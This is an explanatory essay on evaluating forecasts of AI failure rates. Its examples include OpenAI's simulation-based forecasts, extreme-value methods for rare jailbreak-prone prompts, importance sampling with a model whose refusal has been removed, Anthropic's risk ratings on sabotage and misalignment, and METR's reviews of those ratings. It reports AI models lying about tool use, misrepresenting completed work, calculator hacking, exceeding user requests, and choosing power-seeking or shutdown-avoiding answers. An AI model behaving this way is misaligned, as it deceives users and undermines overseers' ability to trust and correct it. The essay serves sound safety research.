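| 20 | 3 misses, 1 false alarm | 3 misses, 2 false alarms | 44 | 53 |
| 50 | 1 miss | no errors | 13 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 miss | 2 misses | 10 | 117 |
| 200 | 2 misses | 1 miss | 129 | 7 |

At a threshold of 10, the ranking depends on the regret of a miss relative to a false alarm. If a miss has k times the regret of a false alarm, total regret is 2k + 1 for simulation and k + 2 for the previous rates. Simulation is better only when k is less than 1, meaning that fixing a category needlessly is worse than leaving a bad one alone. For any k, simulation is better at thresholds of 20 and 100, and the previous rates are better at 50 and 200.

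Counting misses gives each one equal weight, but calculator hacking exceeded a threshold of 10 cases per 100,000 by 25, while sexual content involving minors exceeded it by only 2. If every case does the same harm and a fix prevents all of them, the threshold is the rate at which a fix is just worth making. The regret of a wrong decision is then the gap between the actual rate and the threshold. At a threshold of 100, simulation's regret is less than a tenth of the other forecast's, because simulation correctly predicted the jump in lying about tools. At a threshold of 200, its regret is about 19 times the other forecast's, because it badly underestimated fabricated facts.

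By the Schervish result, the logarithmic score is a weighted average of these regrets over all thresholds. A forecast with lower regret at some thresholds and higher regret at others can therefore easily show no overall advantage, as happened here. But anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the outcomes could pick one that favoured either forecast.

Neither forecast helps much if a developer uses a threshold of 10 and mainly wants to avoid misses. Fifteen of the 20 categories had actual rates of at least 10, so fixing all 20 without a forecast would have produced five false alarms and no misses. That is better than following either forecast if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

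Such a developer could leave itself a margin and fix every category with a forecast of 5 or more. Simulation would then produce one miss and two false alarms, while using the previous rates would produce no misses and three false alarms. A margin can make up for small errors, but simulation's remaining miss is calculator hacking, which it underestimated by a factor of 21. To catch it, the developer would have to act on a forecast of 1.7, which would mean fixing every category except extremism.

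All these figures are approximate. Even for the same model, rates often change more from week to week than they do between one model and the next, so a category with a rate of 11 or 12 might fall below 10 in another fortnight.

### Categories of unequal severity

The counts also treat all 20 categories as equally serious. At a threshold of 20, both forecasts miss emotional reliance and calculator hacking. Simulation's third miss is the model claiming to have had real-world experiences, and the third miss of the forecast from previous rates is hate. Most people would consider hate worse to release, which favours simulation. At a threshold of 10, simulation's extra miss is calculator hacking, which reduces trust somewhat but poses little danger. A developer that cared little about calculator hacking might reasonably prefer simulation there too.

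The preregistered score counts every flagged reply equally, regardless of severity, so common categories dominate it. The gap between the two forecasts for fabricated facts affected the result about 230 times as much as the gap for sexual content involving minors.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category. With a threshold of 10, both forecasts missed sexual content involving minors, but with a threshold of 5 for that category, both would have led to a fix. A plant would similarly use a lower C/L for pumps whose breakdowns cost more. OpenAI has begun to sort results by severity. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more useful than a plain count, but it doesn't establish how many minor incidents are as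 bad as one serious one.

### Policies and costs that OpenAI hasn't published

A decision score for the release should use the forecasts OpenAI had in March, because the revised ones date from April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives these early forecasts, made by simulation, for the 11 categories of disallowed content. They include 5.0 cases per 100,000 for sexual content involving minors, 9.6 for emotional reliance and 20.1 for hate. At a threshold of 10, the March forecasts give two misses among these categories, and the April forecasts give one.

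In the card, OpenAI forecast that rates would fall in 8 of the 11 categories, but in the later study they rose in 8. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts because other safeguards would stop some bad replies, but the real rates were higher in 10 of the 11 categories. Changes in measurement may explain part of the discrepancy. For example, GPT-5.2's rate for hate is 27.1 in the card and 17.9 in the study.

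OpenAI concluded in March that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. By the study's figures, extremism then rose more than fivefold from a very low level, while hate and emotional reliance more than doubled. The card doesn't define "very significant", so it's unclear whether these increases make the conclusion wrong. OpenAI wrote that it used the forecasts mainly to check for deterioration and would have investigated further if it had seen more. It didn't say how much deterioration would have prompted an investigation, or how serious a false alarm or missed deterioration would be.

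Later releases have the same gap. OpenAI wrote in June that simulation had already informed safeguards and deployment decisions, but gave no example. Tests before GPT-5.6's release in July showed that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for. OpenAI noted that the absolute rates were low and released the model. That may have been sensible, but if OpenAI had written down a policy beforehand, others could have checked whether the forecast should have changed the decision, as bank supervisors can when they count exceptions.

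### Independent grading and public conversations

The same AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies behind both the forecasts and the measured outcomes. Suppose it detects only half of all hateful replies. A forecast of 20 per 100,000 would then match a measured rate of 20, although users had received 40. Using one grader throughout is a good way to test whether the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't measure how much harm users encountered, which matters more for a decision score.

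The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some categories of misbehaviour. If a later model's reasoning no longer showed that a fact was invented, the grader would flag fewer fabrications even if the model invented just as many.

Interpreting an unwelcome result also takes judgement. The simulation for GPT-5.5 suggested that the model would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its procedure for removing personal details from conversations had caused false positives, and promised to investigate. The explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI could check it. NASA had also found reasons to discount the damage to its O-rings. An outside grader with access to a sample of the conversations could settle such questions.

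Outsiders can't see private conversations, so the OpenAI researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. People agreed to share them in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

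Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but too imprecise for most thresholds, because a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

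The errors were far larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats with old models, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the deception categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

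Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI. Nobody has yet checked WildChat forecasts against another company's private data, so it is unclear how large the errors are for other developers' models.

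### Outcomes for models that a developer fixes or holds back

The forecasts could be rescored because GPT-5.4 was released and nobody could have acted on the April forecasts before then. If people followed a policy of acting on forecasts, some of that evidence would be lost. If a forecast of 50 per 100,000 led to more training and the released model then had a rate of 5 per 100,000, it would be unclear whether the training worked or the forecast was too high. Maintenance data are censored in the same way when engineers replace a part before it fails.

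Unlike an airline, a developer can keep the unfixed model and have it replay the conversations that users later have with the released one. This would estimate the missing outcome without exposing anyone to the unfixed model, but the estimate would include any errors from the simulated environment. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, calculator hacking still came out far below its real rate. If OpenAI had held the model back, such a replay would have seemed to confirm the forecast of 1.7.

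## Forecasting AI failures too rare to appear in testing

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulated conversations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and some dangerous failures are far rarer. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A developer who tests a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including any such prompt, but ten billion uses after release would include about 100. By the 3/n rule, a million tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, which is 300 times the true rate.

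To forecast such failures, a developer has to learn from prompts that the model handled safely. Researchers do this by measuring how close each test prompt came to causing a failure.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one try and a harmful one on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful reply the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Two prompts that both got safe replies may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. The method uses the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more prompts after release. Similarly, an engineer could inspect 1,000 engines and use the wear on the ten worst to forecast the wear on the worst engine in a fleet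 of 100,000.

The researchers first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The highest score among n prompts should be near the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast score, which converts back into a probability:

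ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of b reversed.) Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima. The highest of many random draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the line becomes straight far enough into the tail.

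Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the other eight scores lie on the line between them. That line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score.

| Number of prompts | Highest score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
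| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to respond with a specific harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability of that response among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

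The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by factors in the thousands to raise the average that high.

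The method also did well at forecasting misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Its average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But a forecast is most useful when testing has not already exposed the problem. The method's advantage was much smaller on questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

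Many prompts can together pose a high risk even if the worst one is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Measuring each prompt's risk with fewer samples

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many other ways. Measuring the full elicitation probability means collecting many replies to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers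 sampled 10,000 replies to each.

To avoid collecting so many replies, they used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, sampled replies from that version, and reweighted them to estimate the original model's risk. For k sampled replies, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × the sum, over harmful replies, of (original model's probability of the reply) / (unsafe version's probability of the reply).

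Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in 10, with each harmful reply 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version will contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 replies sampled gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies 90% of the time. In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many replies.

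The estimates also revealed how much wording matters. For one question about demeaning someone, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the model Phi-4's estimated risk from about 1 in 200 billion to about 1 in 700. A test set that contains only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the danger. (The lower figure is uncertain, since 10,000 brute-force samples can't check a probability that small.)

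Pernice and Aranguri mix a model's outputs with those of a copy that no longer refuses requests. As the mixture approaches the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original's rate. They needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling to tell which prompts would get a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 tries. But they judged the method by AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks prompts, and a release threshold depends on the probabilities themselves.

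Schwarzer and Niekum object that methods like importance sampling deliberately cause many failures during testing. This is a serious concern when testing an agent that can act on real systems, though a small one for text that stays in a laboratory.

### Why the forecasts miss

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares Jones and colleagues' method with measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict the temperature deeper down. The prediction fails if the water suddenly gets colder below the deepest point measured. Prompts can change just as abruptly, and Schwarzer and Niekum work out how much this and other causes contribute to the method's error.

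Some of the error is noise. The highest score in a test of 1,000 prompts might belong to a one-in-300 prompt or a one-in-5,000 prompt, but the method always treats it as roughly one in 1,000. With a line through ten scores, this makes the forecast somewhat too high on average. The forecast is also too low if the true scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Finally, the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that users will send after release, such as the one-in-100-million prompt. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

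Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. These figures show the method at its weakest, because they come from only 44 test prompts and the least favourable deployment size. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the length of a reply, the forecasts were usually too high.

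A developer could try to check whether the tail is straight before trusting the line, but that takes far more data than fitting the line. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one. In a test with 2,000 prompts, with the top 100 counted as the tail, perturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. By the formula Zhou uses, an estimate from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the ten scores that determine Jones and colleagues' line are too few to tell whether the tail is straight. However, Zhou found that, on a suitable scale, the tails of toxicity ratings for four models were close to exponential, which gives the straight line some support.

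### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the AI model instead of the forecasting method. In decision-focused maintenance, engineers retrain the forecaster without changing the engine. Schwarzer and Niekum's proposal is more like redesigning an engine part so that it wears gradually instead of snapping.

At each training step, the computer splits a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits a line to the highest test scores and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error between that line and the highest deployment scores. A separate penalty discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts.

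The main experiment was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and each simulated deployment had 891. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks, so most test sets contained none. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60 on average. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of about 57, and this fell to less than 2. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

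In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which cut it by a factor of 15. The new method was better only after the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

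If a forecast is too high, this kind of training can make it accurate by making the model as dangerous as predicted. When the researchers trained without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their safeguard, the improving-only mask, blocks any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk score. Lowering one score can still raise another because all prompts share the same model parameters. The researchers also measured the actual risk.

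Adding the mask to that early training procedure made the model much safer but the forecasts worse, with a squared error of 6.4. The final procedure, which trained for longer and drew a new random split at every step, improved both safety and the forecasts.

A model could also lower its score without becoming safer, because the score covered only the first word of a reply and the model might learn to leak the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. A more obvious failure occurred in the first runs on toxic prompts, when the models' replies to ordinary questions collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. Limiting how far scores could move during training avoided this and still cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

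These results apply to the kinds of attack that appeared in training. A developer who has never seen the one-in-100-million prompt can't put anything like it in the simulated deployment, so the model may still fail unpredictably on that prompt.

### Risk scores and engine sensors

An elicitation probability resembles an engine's sensor readings in that both measure how close a system is to failure before it fails, although an engine wears out over time, whereas a model's risk varies from prompt to prompt. Either measurement is useful as a forecast only if someone knows which values precede a failure. Engineers learn this by running engines until they fail. Researchers can do something similar for harmful text by generating thousands of dangerous replies in a laboratory, where no one acts on them.

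Nobody has comparable data for the worst AI failures, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. A risk score can estimate how often a model would give an attacker useful instructions, but not how often those instructions would lead to an attack. A harmful reply is a precursor of disaster, as O-ring erosion was on the Space Shuttle. The link between test results and disaster is even weaker for misaligned actions, because a model that picks the power-seeking answer in a quiz may behave differently when it could gain real power.

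### The cost of forecasting too low or too high

Suppose a developer forecasts p, the elicitation probability of the worst prompt that users will find. Once someone finds it, others copy it and send it 1,000 times, and each harmful reply does $100,000 of damage, so releasing the model costs $100 million times p on average. Delaying the release to fix the problem costs $1 million and always works. The two costs are equal at p = 0.01, so the developer releases the model only if the forecast is below that threshold. Perfect foresight here means knowing the true value of p.

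| True probability | Forecast | Action | Decision loss (million dollars) | Regret (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.05 (100 times too high) | Delay | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 (10 times too high) | Delay | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 (10 times too low) | Release | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 (100 times too low) | Release | 50 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 (10 times too low) | Delay | 1 | 0 |

A forecast that is too high causes a delay at worst, while the harm from one that is too low grows with the true risk. The last error does no harm because the forecast is still above the threshold.

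Schwarzer and Niekum's training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally because, they argue, a developer can add a safety margin to an accurate forecast. That is sensible, but to choose that margin the developer has to know how large the errors are. In Jones and colleagues' tests, 28% of forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. If large errors were as common among the low forecasts as among the high ones, about 10% of all forecasts (28% of the 34%) would be too low by more than a factor of ten, and a tenfold margin wouldn't cover them.

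A developer unsure of its costs could average the regret over several thresholds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does this with a proper score that weights each threshold θ by (θ + ε)^(−α). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a forecast is zero, and a larger α puts more weight on low thresholds. The Brier score corresponds to α = 0 and, for rare events, the logarithmic score corresponds to α ≈ 1.

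The formula shows that the usual accuracy scores penalize overestimates of a rare event more heavily than underestimates. The Brier score penalizes a tenfold overestimate about 100 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, and the logarithmic score about five times as heavily. The two errors count equally when α is 1.5. The score favours caution only when α is above 1.5, and at 2 it penalizes the underestimate about five times as heavily as the overestimate.

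The choice of α changed which method scored better when Parulekar and Liu estimated how often small language models would produce particular rare words. They used about four billion samples to determine the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their own method beat the best earlier one on two models and tied on a third with α at 1.5, but the earlier method won with α at 2 because it tended to overestimate.

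### Held-out prompts as a substitute deployment

A developer can score its forecasts in this way before any real catastrophe. It sets aside, say, 100,000 prompts, makes a forecast from 1,000 others, and applies its release policy to the forecast. Then it measures the riskiest of the held-out prompts and calculates the regret. Repeating this for many behaviours and earlier models builds a track record that includes both misses and false alarms. No outcomes are censored, because the developer can measure the held-out prompts whether or not it releases the model.

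The repetitions need to be independent. If a developer splits the same prompts 200 times, the same few dangerous prompts will determine nearly every result. Jones and colleagues avoided this by using sets that didn't overlap, but they had 100,000 prompts per substance, so they could simulate only one deployment of 90,000 prompts for each. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, and a random split puts versions of nearly every request on both sides, which makes the test easier than one on new requests would be.

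Real users' prompts also differ from those in a held-out set. Attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and Jones and colleagues didn't test forecasts against this kind of adaptation.

Even a perfect record on held-out prompts is weak evidence about much rarer ones. A set of 100,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing a one-in-100-million prompt. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a general version of this limit. Two forecasts can differ greatly in the far tail and still have almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule, because the cases where they differ are so rare. The score can test a forecast of the worst prompt in 100,000, but beyond that the developer has to assume that the trend continues. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the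 tests. Going from a million test prompts to ten billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, with no held-out set large enough to check the result.

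## Developers' risk reports and the decision to release

Developers have to decide whether to use and release their models, even though no set of test prompts is large enough to check a forecast of an AI catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its judgement in a risk report every three to six months. The forecasts in these reports have very high stakes and are stated almost entirely in words rather than numbers.

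### Ratings in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated four ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage: a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organization that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research: AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power or create further AI risks | Very low |
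| Known chemical or biological weapons: individuals or small groups get help in making them | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: better-resourced groups create something far worse than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The sabotage rating mainly concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The two weapons ratings concern misuse. The report gives no probability for any of the four ratings, but it illustrates how bad sabotage could be with the example of a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

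Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August supports its misalignment rating with a chain of eight claims. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument. The report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to stop. It then separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from unknown misalignment, which may show up in many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind,

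risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

With numbers, this formula would give an expected loss that a company could compare with the cost of a delay. For example, a 1% probability of misalignment, a trillion dollars of harm and safeguards that stop 90% of it give an expected loss of a billion dollars. But the report uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" instead. If the first could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the second could leave from 20% to 50% of the harm, the expected loss could vary by a factor of 250.

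Estimating the terms in such a formula requires data from more than one incident. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula for automated systems in general and apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They infer from that loss a 98% probability of failure each time the firm deployed software. This treats the loss from one disastrous day as if it were the average loss per deployment.

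Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" between February and August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz says that the claims in the August report pointed to a very low risk, and that Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That seems a sensible precaution, but readers can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove.

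These ratings inform broad decisions. The February report covered all of Anthropic's activities, with a focus on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had already released. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. The August report also covered two unreleased models, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. A low rating therefore supports continuing many activities at once and does not lead to a single decision that an outsider could later score.

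### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August misalignment rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

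The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. Suppose a method gives a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 54% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. The reason for the agreement also matters, because a rating that depends on limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

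Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing.

Earlier reviews also found the conclusion more convincing than the evidence for it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, which depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

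By August, the forecast for automated research was so close to a threshold that its wording mattered. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

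Nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to settle the question. METR also estimated how quickly the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising compared with their earlier pace. Its main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about as well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. A policy with a threshold at 2 treats "slightly less than 2" and "about 2" as opposites, although they are practically the same forecast.

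METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate if faster progress is itself the danger. But the public can't weigh most of this evidence and has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

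### Misuse with and without safeguards

A forecast can guide a decision about safeguards only if it gives the risk both with and without them. The Forecasting Research Institute published such a forecast in 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

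The median expert put the annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if such models came with protections against misuse and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If these estimates are right, the safeguards would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average, because they cut the risk by 1.1 percentage points. A government could compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards, which it couldn't do if it were told only that the risk would fall from "low" to "very low".

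The forecast is numerical but still hard to score. If no such epidemic occurred, it would take about 250 years for the record to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. But researchers could check one part of the study almost at once. The typical expert did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts may still be right about the epidemic risk at each level of capability, but the higher figure would apply years earlier than they expected.

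Forecasts of misuse are harder to score than forecasts of a model's own failures, partly because attackers, unlike worn pumps, adapt to the measures taken against them. They share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A safeguard may therefore stop a smaller share of attacks next year than it did last year. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged this and described continuous monitoring for new jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request.

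The harm an AI system caused is also difficult to measure. Anthropic (2026), in a report on people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, tries to measure how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 30 companies with Claude's help, and similar groups without AI manage 20. Claude may have added ten break-ins, or none if this group was skilled enough to manage 30 on its own. If the group would otherwise have used another company's model, Anthropic's release made no difference, even if AI did. The decision loss of releasing the model depends on which of these comparisons the scorer chooses.

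Safeguards also prevent us from observing what would have happened without them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Nobody can tell how many of those attempts would have led to a weapon.

From May 2025 to April 2026, an accident at Anthropic left traffic from the contractors who rate its models' replies without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The February report, written during that period, listed real-time filters among the protections behind its "very low but not negligible" rating.

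Anthropic could use those exchanges to find out what people ask for when the filters are off. But if a search found no misuse, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 such contractors were misusing the models. That would reveal little about attackers, because they don't usually work as contractors rating chatbot replies.

### Whose costs set the threshold

To calculate decision loss, someone has to put a number on the harm from a delay and the harm from a catastrophe. With the pumps, the same plant paid for both the overhauls and the breakdowns. A developer that delays a release loses revenue and ground to its competitors, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

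Suppose a release might cause a catastrophe, and a delay costing $1 billion would prevent it. The catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, of which the developer would lose $20 billion before going bankrupt. The developer's threshold for delaying is then a 5% probability of catastrophe (1/20), while society's is 0.1% (1/1,000). Three forecasters give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.5% and 3%, and the correct probability is 0.5%.

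| Forecast | Action at the developer's threshold | Developer's expected loss | Action at society's threshold | Society's expected loss | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release | $0.1 billion | Release | $5 billion | 0.046 |
| 0.5% (correct) | Release | $0.1 billion | Delay | $1 billion | 0.031 |
| 3% | Release | $0.1 billion | Delay | $1 billion | 0.048 |

At the developer's threshold, every forecast leads to release, so all three have the same decision loss. Always reporting low risk would score the same as these forecasts, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Forecasts that can't change the developer's decision may still be useful to others, such as a government deciding whether to regulate.

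At society's threshold, the score penalizes the forecaster who said 0.01%. It gives the correct forecast and one six times too high the same score, because both lead to the same decision. The logarithmic score ranks the correct forecast first, but only on average over many releases. At a true rate of 0.5%, the first catastrophe would typically come after a hundred or more releases.

Developers have a serious case for setting their own policies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full a reply by Amodei, who describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in which the company raises standards across the industry by demonstrating responsible practices. He argues that this works far better for a company at the frontier. If so, falling behind would harm safety as well as revenue. He also points to decisions that hurt the company commercially, including strong filters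 against biological misuse and support for California's AI safety law. Developers also know their own models best, and a rule written years ahead may block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

Another argument for releasing a model is that rivals will release similar ones anyway. Anthropic's reports therefore estimate two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is what the company's models add to the risk from other developers, and absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

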